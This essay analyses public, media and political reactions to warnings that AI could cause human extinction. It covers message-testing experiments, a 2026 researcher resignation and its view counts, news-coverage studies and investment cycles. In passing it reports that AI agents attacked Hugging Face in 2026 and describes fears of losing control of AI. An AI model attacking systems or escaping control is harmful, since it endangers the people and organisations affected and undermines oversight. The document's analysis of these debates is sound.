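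The extinction headlines in the February experiment also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distracting people from it. A frightening story may make the whole technology look more dangerous. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that welcomes the study, complains that Hoes dismissed extinction as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. Her dismissiveness should make the findings more credible, since she evidently had no wish to help the movement.

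Participants in the experiments saw only five headlines, far fewer than they would see in months of news coverage, and nobody checked whether the effects lasted. Participants also didn't have to choose between harms when rating them, because they could give every one the highest score. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank harms and offered some a petition to sign, which come closer to testing whether the harms compete for attention, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

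The bigger gap is the third premise, which is about institutions. A survey respondent can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee that spends its week on superintelligence has to postpone its hearing on deepfakes. Editors and funders also have limited space and money. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open how institutions set agendas, award money and regulate. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate threats, such as cyberattacks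 and child sexual exploitation material.

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't refute Lennard's complaint, because it is mainly about powerful executives. But her own example has not turned out as she feared. Voters opposed data centres in November's ballot measures despite the many extinction warnings that autumn.

### Which harms move people to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran the most relevant test of what makes people act. In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, it assigned 3,467 British adults at random to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to do something about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, reports several of the scores out of 100:

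- Environmental harm: 100
- Job losses: 58
- Harm to relationships: 38
- Human extinction: 14, the lowest of all the harms in the trial

The perfect score for environmental harm suggests that the lab set its most effective message at 100 and scored the others relative to it. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the gap between 14 and 100 might represent a large difference in willingness or quite a small one. The index is useful for ranking harms, but it can't be used to estimate how many extra supporters a different message would bring.

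The lab's earlier funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, gives some idea of what the score may contain. The lab planned to compare eight groups and record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. In the trial itself, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some were willing to do more than state their views. That figure covers all participants and doesn't show which message produced the signatures. The lab had asked for $52,750 to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use. Its donors over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, but the proposal doesn't establish who eventually paid for the trial.

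Existential risk also came last in an American test from October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people sets of four messages, chosen at random from 18, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. The messages covered six themes, with three on each. Jobs had the highest average score, and children also did well. Existential risk did relatively well among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth.

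This method, called maximum difference scaling, produces a clear ranking because people can't rate every message highly. But it relies on people to judge which messages would move them, and it has no control group, so extinction could come last and still work much better than saying nothing. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise the public. The result went against their own experience, because they describe themselves as people who had already been moved to act by warnings of mortal danger.

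The rankings from the two tests are more similar at the bottom than at the top. The American researchers did not include the environment, which ranked first in Britain, and jobs ranked first in their test but scored only 58 in the British one. Their focus groups may help explain the difference. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they could find a message about jobs compelling and still not sign anything.

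Another American experiment supports the British result on the environment. In a preregistered study, Brodeur and two co-authors tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 people. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. The experiment did not test extinction warnings, but if the same is true of them, the movement may gain less public support from eminent scientists' signatures than it hopes.

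*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than statistics did. This approach is hard to apply to extinction, which has no victims yet. Campaigners can invent a victim, but the story may then sound like science fiction.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng objects to this kind of research altogether. He says he respects but deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction, and that he distrusts organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn it against AI. He was apparently writing about the Social Change Lab trial. His objection has some force, since these tests identify messages that work, whether or not they are true, and an organisation that fears extinction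 but talks only about water use is hiding its main concern. But someone can sincerely worry about both, and Ng has his own position to defend, since he wants a federal law to override state limits on AI development. He also claims that his community "beat back" the extinction argument, but a trial run only once can't show that the argument used to work better, let alone who defeated it.

### Why concern may not lead to action

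Extinction warnings can make people more concerned without making them do much about it. Hoes and Gilardi found that the warnings change how people rate AI, while the message tests suggest that messages about other topics are better at getting people to act. People only have to accept that a danger exists to be concerned about it, but to act they also need to think it affects them, know what to do and believe that doing it might help.

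The clearest evidence comes from climate change, where researchers compared a "doom and gloom" message with other messages in 63 countries. Their sample of more than 59,000 people is far larger than any in the AI experiments, according to Resilience. The gloomy message was very effective at getting people to share information online. But Scientific American reports that it had no effect on their beliefs about climate change or support for climate policy, and that it reduced the effort they put into a task that led to tree planting. A campaign using such a message could therefore spread widely on social media while reducing how much its audience does for the cause.

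Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings may fail. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their experiment measured which messages people preferred and did not test these explanations. The first fits poorly with their own findings, because the focus groups on children kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide, and messages about children did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also scored higher than those about existential risk. People seem able to face a reminder of death when they can picture it happening to someone they know.

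The third reason fits the evidence better. The post about the British trial concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and "fightable". The petitioners in Pennsylvania had such a target, which opponents of superintelligence lack. If this is what holds people back, giving them something useful to do would help, as well as changing the subject.

Averages across the whole public may also be the wrong measure for part of the movement. A message that persuades one person in 100 to change careers and leaves the rest unmoved would do badly in all these tests, yet the movement recruited many of its members in much this way. Campaigners also aim some warnings at politicians. The same post opposes leading with extinction in public campaigns, but credits ControlAI's three-person team with using it to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures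 publicly. This suggests that a message can work on lawmakers even when it fails to mobilise their voters, but it doesn't show that extinction was the best argument, because no comparison group of parliamentarians heard about jobs instead.

### Before and after September 2026

All these experiments took place before the Hugging Face attack and the alarm of September 2026. Early that month, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the extinction debate to millions of people who had never heard of it, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) judged that no earlier warning, such as Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI in 2024, had produced quite the same effect.

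The older results might change in either direction. In 2024, researchers had to describe a loss of control hypothetically, but they could now cite the Hugging Face attack. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger more likely when they can easily recall an example. But the attack may seem as remote from most people's lives as the old scenarios did, which would fit Quinnipiac's finding that pessimism about AI in daily life did not grow after the attack.

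A new experiment could also be misleading, because many people in its control group would have spent the autumn reading about extinction. Five more headlines might then have almost no further effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the warnings don't work when they had already worked. Hoes and Gilardi's test of the distraction hypothesis has a similar problem. It used a few headlines in a fairly calm period, so it is weak evidence about weeks in which extinction dominated the news.

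News had already affected at least one of these studies. While Social Change Lab was collecting data, the Grok chatbot caused a scandal by generating sexualised images, and anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers. If one scandal could change answers that much within a week, the rankings from before September may no longer hold. Researchers would need to repeat the trials to find out whether extinction still ranks last.

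## News and social media attention

Several people have left AI companies since 2023 and warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. They made similar arguments but received very different amounts of attention, so comparing their cases helps separate the effect of the message from the effect of its timing.

### Four resignations

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives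 view counts for Leike's and Sharma's posts on X, and Axios gives one for Coxon's:

| Date | Who | Main outlet | Reported views | Coxon's views as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Hinton | Newspaper interview | – | – |
| May 2024 | Leike | X | 6.1 million, period not stated | 18 |
| February 2026 | Sharma | X | About 1 million in 48 hours | 110 |
| September 2026 | Coxon | X | More than 110 million within days | 1 |

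The multiples depend on when the views were counted. By 13 September, when paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, recorded 169 million views for Coxon's post, the multiples had grown to 28 and 169. Leike's total may include more than two years of later views, in which case 18 understates the gap between the two posts in their first few days. The comparison with Sharma is fairer because it covers roughly the same period for both posts. Lichtenberg's article, published less than 48 hours after Coxon's post, already put that post above 100 million views, at least 100 times Sharma's total.

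X can count several views from the same reader, so Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) goes too far in saying that 100 million people saw the posts. The gap between the two posts is smaller in reposts than in views. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts in 48 hours and Coxon's had 164,000 in five days, or 33 times as many. Sharma's warning had about 200 views per repost and Coxon's had about 1,000. Much of the difference in reach may have come from X's recommendation system, a few very large accounts and links in the news, and not only from more people choosing to pass the warning on.

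Audience size is also a poor guide to influence. There is no comparable view count for Hinton, but within weeks of his resignation the UN Secretary-General was repeating the fears of scientists like him.

### The week of 8 September

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had been at OpenAI for most of that time and at Anthropic for only four months.

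People more senior than Coxon were already voicing doubts. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026). Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

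On the evening of 8 September, California time, Coxon published seven posts. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...", and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted their fear in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but felt it had to win the race because it expected nobody else to act responsibly. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

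The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also supported Coxon's account. Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic before joining METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, called it "broadly accurate".

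Both men also made reassuring remarks, which spread less widely. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models was low and that he feared a future superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" at the moment.

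American politicians of both parties responded within about two days. The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, saying Washington "needs to wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted the House Speaker to call a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was more worried about falling behind China.

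In Britain, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* put Hubinger's warning beside a remark by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "poses risks to our national security", but Burnham was answering a question about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from the government's testing institute. The former minister Darren Jones responded more directly. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on developing superintelligence safely, which he stressed would not be a ban on innovation. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers then urged Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach. The next day, Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, wrote that Parliament had invited Coxon to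 give evidence.

Some of these responses had started before the resignation. On 8 September, hours before Coxon posted, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill that the 70 lawmakers supported. Bernie Sanders was already drafting his own legislation. Campaigners who had a demand ready could attach it to the news. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI called the outcry "a prime opportunity" for governments to start working towards a worldwide prohibition. The resignation gave existing proposals a much larger audience, but it is harder to find a proposal that it prompted.

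### From September to November

The post collected nearly all of its known views in its first five days. Kiến Thức's *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030* ("Former Anthropic expert warns of AI risks before 2030"), a Vietnamese article online by mid-October, reports about 171 million views in under a week, barely more than the 13 September count. It also says that Coxon had spent about five years at the two companies. The story had lost some accuracy by the time it reached the Vietnamese press, and the article is weak evidence that many people were still following it in October.

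Reporters were still interested in Coxon in November, though increasingly in his character. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he had kept his OpenAI shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes his answer: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." He also said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic and might have done more good by staying to work on safety. After several days of ridicule, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations.

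Ten days after the Stanford talk, Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The news agency AFP interviewed him there, and The Standard published the report as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He repeated his warning and called AI "a political problem now, not a technical problem". This time the news was the share sale, and Coxon was a well-known person to ask about it.

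His experience suggests that social media attention fades faster than journalists' interest. The attention on X lasted about a week, but it made him famous enough that journalists returned to him more than two months later. That gave the movement a spokesman it had not chosen, whose remarks about money could now embarrass it.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was ready. When Hinton resigned, people were mostly astonished by AI, and there was no backlash that his warning could add to. By September 2026 Americans were angry about data centres, and politicians had noticed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, quoted by Kiến Thức, similarly says that disputes over data centres, jobs and AI's social effects are building support for stricter rules. The timing fits this explanation, but anger at a company over electricity prices doesn't make someone believe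 that its products may kill everyone. It may only make them more willing to share bad news about the company.

A second explanation is that the danger had become easier to imagine. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Coxon mentioned the attack in his posts. Sharma had no such example to cite in February. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said problems of controlling AI were moving from hypothetical to real.

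paddo, a software blogger, doubts that the message itself explains the reach and credits the replies. Earlier resignations had met with silence from the companies, but this time senior people agreed in public. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", though he did not want the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested. Axios also thought that Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive. But nobody has published an hourly count that would show how far the post had spread before he replied. Colleagues may have spoken up partly because it was already everywhere.

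Comparing five warnings gives some reason to doubt all three explanations. The fifth is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which staff at the leading companies published in July 2026.

| Warning | Backlash against AI | Recent attack by AI agents | Public agreement from senior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | Little | No | Some, in that month's extinction statement |
| Leike, May 2024 | Little | No | No |
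| Sharma, February 2026 | Growing | No | No |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Strong | Yes | Yes |

The July letter had every advantage in the table, including the signature of OpenAI's chief scientist, yet Lichtenberg finds that it drew a weaker political response than Coxon did. Those advantages may have been necessary for the outcry, but they were not enough. The wording probably mattered too, since the letter asked in careful language for the means to slow AI down later, while Coxon and Hubinger said that everyone might die. Their posts also followed another six weeks of alarming news, including OpenAI's pause of some of its training in August.

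Luck may account for some of the rest. Lichtenberg describes a theory by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about "availability cascades", in which people repeat a fear, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and still more people repeat it. This can happen without any change in the evidence. Research on the related "information cascade", in which people copy what others appear to believe, finds that something trivial can start one, such as which large account shares a post first.

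Sensible people can end up in an information cascade. Suppose, for example, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and everyone has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first two people follow their clues and say that the claim is true. A third person whose own clue suggests that it is false should still agree with them, because two clues outweigh one. So should everyone after her. A million people may then agree because of just two clues, and the chance that they are all wrong is still one in five, as it was after the first two spoke.

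A cascade can thus spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is no reason either to dismiss him or to think he was more likely than Sharma to be right. People who call the episode a panic have described how the belief spread, but they would need a separate argument to show that it was mistaken.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes what happened inside the companies as a different process, a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already think once enough others have made it safe to do so. If Hubinger and the others were doing this, their replies were evidence for Coxon's central claim about what the builders of AI believe. But they did not show that the belief is correct, because if the community is as close-knit as Ahmed's study suggests, its members could have acquired their fears from each other years before revealing them.

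### What newspapers cover

Unlike view counts, which describe single posts, studies of news content show what the press covers over months or years. Communication researchers have long argued that the media influence what people think about more than what they conclude. If so, coverage should affect how important extinction risk seems to people, which is the weak point in the movement's polling, more than whether they believe in it. Research in Sweden supports part of this, since issues that received more coverage in the traditional news media later seemed more important to the public.

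Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, asked who leads the Swedish debate about AI. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74, excluding those that mentioned AI only in passing. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, politicians 14, people from non-governmental organisations 10, and people with both a company and a university post four.

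Three researchers then classified the risk at the centre of each article's argument as short-term (a concrete problem in the near future) or long-term (hypothetical or existential). From 2022 onwards the articles put more emphasis on short-term risks. This is striking because the period includes the pause letter and the extinction statement, and because two prominent advocates of the movement's case, Tegmark and the mathematician Olle Häggström, are Swedish. But the sample is small, and the researchers divided the articles among themselves, so it is hard to tell whether they would have classified the same article the same way.

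A much larger study reached a compatible result. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had the language model GPT-4o list every harm from AI that an article reported, which produced 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Ranked by how often they appeared, the six categories were:

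1. Societal risks
2. Legal and rights-related risks
3. Content safety risks
4. Cognitive risks
5. Existential risks
6. Environmental risks

In this sample, extinction therefore did not dominate the news, even in the years of the movement's breakthrough. That weakens the first premise of the distraction argument, that warnings about extinction take up a great deal of attention. A version of the complaint could still hold, because the ranking averages nearly three years and could hide a few weeks in spring 2023 when extinction dominated coverage. The ranking also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably underrepresented.

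Environmental harm came last in the 2022–2024 coverage, but within two years of the study's final month, electricity and water had become leading reasons for Americans to oppose data centres. This is a reason not to read too much into such rankings. Both studies ended well before Coxon resigned, so they can't show what share of the news extinction took up that autumn. Allaham and colleagues' method could be repeated month by month to measure it.

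### Deference to insiders

Critics of the September coverage objected more to whom reporters believed than to how much they published. Prospect describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Like Emily Bender, the magazine said reporters were too quick to trust people in the industry, and it found remarkably little questioning of where their claims came from. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave the power companies already have untouched.

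The technology journalist Karl Bode is harsher. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says that ad-funded news outlets stirred up hysteria over claims by young men who lacked the experience or credentials to make them. He says the coverage left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation", though he considers the collapse of American regulators the deadlier problem. He also says Coxon predicted software with full human awareness, but the posts described systems that could hack anything and acquire money and power, which would not require awareness.

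Some research supports the complaint. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Canadian study by Dandurand and others, which found that mainstream media avoided controversies over AI and that journalists were in a weak position when dealing with technical experts. In Canada this deference helped promote the industry. It could just as easily help an insider who warns that the industry will soon cause human extinction.

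The best reply is that insiders know some things nobody else can report. An outside scholar of AI's social effects could not have revealed that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, thought the company had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. His admission is also more credible because it could have hurt Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares, although some readers took it for advertising. Coxon had less to gain from promoting the company because, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he left two months before he would have owned any of its shares.

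That reply covers what people at the companies believe and how they are preparing, but not the 10%, which Hubinger offered as a personal view. No experiment inside Anthropic measures the chance of human extinction, and years of training language models don't qualify anyone to judge how governments, armies or electricity grids would respond to a hostile AI. A reporter could have accepted his word that the company had no plan and still asked how he arrived at the number.

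## Investment booms and doubts

The existential-risk movement's standing has only sometimes risen and fallen with investors' confidence in AI. A link would be natural, because investors and people who fear AI both believe the technology will become far more powerful than it is today. Talk of extinction might therefore sound plausible during a boom and foolish once investors lose faith. The two did move together in 2023 and late 2025, but the movement lost ground during the boom of 2024, gained it during the boom of 2026, and kept its gains when share prices fell that autumn.

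### Four episodes

| Period | Market indicators | The movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The chip maker Nvidia first touches a market value of $1 trillion on 30 May. | Gains standing and influence. The extinction statement comes out the same day. |
| 2024–early 2025 | Nvidia passes $3 trillion in June 2024. Big technology companies invest heavily in data centres throughout. | Loses influence. Newsom vetoes SB 1047, and Trump orders the removal of barriers to AI. |
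| August–December 2025 | The S&P 500 share index loses $1 trillion in value in August. In October the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund warn of a bubble. | Loses standing in Washington, though California passes SB 53. |
| 2026 | The rocket and AI company SpaceX raises $75 billion in June, and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November. The Nasdaq index falls more than 11% between early October and 19 November. | Gains standing. By December Congress has several bills before it. |

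Nvidia's share price rose 16-fold between October 2022 and October 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* The movement gained and then lost influence during that rise, so investors' enthusiasm can't explain the change. Big technology companies were still investing in data centres when politicians stopped listening to the movement's warnings. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, puts that investment at $750 billion over 2024 and 2025.

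A boom probably helps people who warn about very powerful AI by making it easier to believe in, but hurts those who ask for restraint by giving governments more growth to lose and companies more money to lobby with. The second effect had barely begun in 2023 and was much stronger a year later. Both effects were present in 2026, when the hacking incidents and the warnings from senior staff may have decided which one prevailed. Four episodes are too few to confirm this explanation, but they rule out a simple link between share prices and the movement's standing.

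### Why GPT-5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had likened it to "a PhD-level expert" in every subject and said it made him feel useless by comparison. Users ran into a series of bugs, and OpenAI cut off access to all its older models without warning but soon restored it. Obsolete notes that the model set benchmark records, but many people found it worse in everyday use.

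The name GPT-5 also raised expectations. A commentator quoted in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* pointed out that OpenAI had given it to a cheap, fast model rather than the more capable one that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger step, and cited METR's measurements as evidence that AI was still advancing quickly. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, was not persuaded by comparisons with earlier models, because critics were only holding GPT-5 to what its promoters had promised. These views are compatible, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall far short of its advertising.

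The doubts soon spread to AI investment. Altman spoke of a bubble at a dinner with reporters. Lichtenberg reports that an MIT study found 95% of corporate pilot projects failing, while Cambridge Judge Business School says the study found 95% of organisations seeing no measurable return. Those claims differ, since a project can work without producing a measurable return, and neither is about what AI will be able to do in five years. The S&P 500 lost about 2% before rising again when the head of the Federal Reserve hinted at lower interest rates. Most Wall Street banks declined to call the AI boom a bubble, and Morgan Stanley expected AI to bring S&P 500 companies $920 billion a year in efficiencies.

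Opinion changed much more than prices did. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that language models would not lead to AGI, cited CNN, The New Yorker and a Wall Street Journal columnist as moving towards his view within about a week. On 19 August the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-wrote a newspaper essay saying that nobody could be sure how soon AGI would arrive. The political scientist Henry Farrell thought this mattered in Washington, where Schmidt had helped to build a consensus based on the assumption that AGI was close.

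### The White House verdict

David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong two days after the launch. In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, he said doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the best models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in different things. He conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports.

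Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

Sacks had a fair point about one version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, since no single machine had pulled far ahead of the rest. But the best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff at the time, the *AI 2027* scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, placed it two years in the future, so no product launch in August 2025 could prove the forecast wrong. Close competition also does little to reassure people who fear a race, because a company with rivals just behind it has less time for safety work. Humans could also lose control gradually, to many systems of similar ability.

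By November Sacks was treating the movement as a powerful opponent. He blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) summarises as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the two backers he named, had lost his fortune three years earlier. Americans who distrust AI mention jobs, electricity bills and fake videos more readily than extinction, and people could have those worries without a hidden campaign.

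### Twenty interviews

Most of the 20 researchers and advocates whom MIT Technology Review interviewed that autumn thought the talk of a bubble was a minor setback and the fuss over GPT-5 a distraction. Some were relieved, including the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who said, "Thank God we have more time." They were more upset about politics, and Kokotajlo described the posts by Sacks and Krishnan as "deranged and/or dishonest".

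Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered a delay of a year or two minor compared with how much expectations had already changed. Before ChatGPT, people in AI had mostly expected AGI to take many decades, and now they mostly expected it within a few years to 20 years. She said that even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on safety.

The relief is some evidence of sincerity, because someone who merely enjoyed the attention would have little reason to welcome a delay, but it is also easy to express in an interview. The magazine chose some of the movement's biggest names, who have staked their careers on the danger and were the people least likely to give up. Twenty such interviews can show that the movement's core stayed committed, but not how many donors, students or congressional aides quietly lost interest.

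### From share prices to extinction

Four separate claims were mixed together in the arguments of late 2025:

- **Valuation:** AI companies' shares cost more than their profits will ever justify.
- **Pace:** AI is improving more slowly than people expected.
- **Imminence:** AGI is not close.
- **Danger:** AGI, if someone built it, would not threaten humanity.

An investment bubble in AI would be weak evidence that AI poses no existential risk, because investors can overpay for a technology that works very well. The railways, for example, survived even though many of their shareholders were ruined. Lichtenberg cites the economic historian Carlota Perez, who found that new technologies since the 18th century had repeatedly produced a bubble and a crash before delivering lasting value.

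Valuations that look absurd can also come to look less so. In August 2025 Marcus estimated the whole sector's revenue at about $25 billion a year, while nearly 500 private AI companies had a combined valuation of $2.7 trillion, more than 100 times as much. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran 2026) reports that Anthropic alone took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's shares may still be too expensive, but Marcus's estimate was out of date in little more than a year. At the end of 2025, The Argument found that many of that year's predictions about AI had done badly because people had based them on whether they liked the technology.

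Slower progress would delay AGI, by an amount that depends on how far away it was to begin with, but would not make it any safer when it came. Marcus treats timing and danger as separate questions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he rejects the idea that AGI is two or three years off, yet says he is "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare" and that even 10 or 20 years would not be long. Schmidt apparently separates the questions too. A few months after Schmidt's essay questioned how soon AGI would arrive, Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review that Schmidt recognised how dangerous it could be.

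A crash would still matter to the movement because training frontier models costs billions, and companies that could no longer raise money would have to slow down whether or not they feared extinction. They would probably cut safety research as well. A boom speeds up development, which makes the danger more urgent if it is real, but neither a crash nor a high share price is evidence of whether it is.

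### "Isn't about imminence"

Stuart Russell told the critics that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence". That is true of his own argument. If people build machines more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, the problem is the same whether they do so in 2030 or 2060.

Critics mock the movement for announcing the end too early, and some of its members have made such announcements. In August 2025, while GPT-5 was disappointing its users, Nate Soares told Wong that "We've run out of time" to put adequate technical safeguards in place, and Max Tegmark told him that "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) interprets *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as claiming that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

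Russell's reply also invites the objection that a prediction of danger with no date can never be proved wrong, because every disappointing model can be treated as a delay. Seismologists also predict that a fault will rupture without saying when, but they can cite past earthquakes as evidence, whereas no superintelligence has existed yet.

The objection is strong against anyone who uses a deadline to get attention and disowns it once it passes. It is weaker against Russell, because evidence other than a missed deadline could count against his claim. His case would weaken if AI systems became easier to correct as they grew more capable, or if researchers found a reliable way to check what goals a system had acquired. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were evidence for his claim. Timing still matters for what the movement asks governments to do. A research programme makes sense against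 a danger 30 years away, but an immediate halt to frontier training is much harder to justify unless the danger is close.

### The marketing charge

Many critics think extinction warnings are a way of selling AI. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Talk of extinction makes a company's product look extraordinarily powerful.
2. That impression attracts investors, customers, recruits and political influence.
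3. These gains are larger than whatever the warnings cost.
4. Companies issue the warnings for the sake of the gains.
5. The warnings therefore give nobody a reason to believe in the danger.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the ways critics say AI companies benefit from warning about existential risk. The warnings suggest that the technology is sophisticated and make jobs at the company sound important. Executives get to dominate the debate about regulation, where they can support burdensome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or call for rules on hypothetical machines to avoid rules on the products they already sell. The warnings also give investors the impression of a race they should join. The list is plausible, but it comes from other people's arguments, and none of the benefits is measured. Bristow and colleagues say only that talking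 about the danger helps technology companies whether or not it is real.

Commentators disagree about what investors want to hear. Karpf thinks investors have to believe in exponential progress because today's products can't justify the spending, and he sees boosters and doomers as telling the same story about that progress. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a simpler pitch, in which AI companies promise employers a machine that can do a worker's job, and the employer and the AI company split the worker's salary. An investor who believes Doctorow's version needs AI to be capable, but gains nothing from the prospect that it will escape human control.

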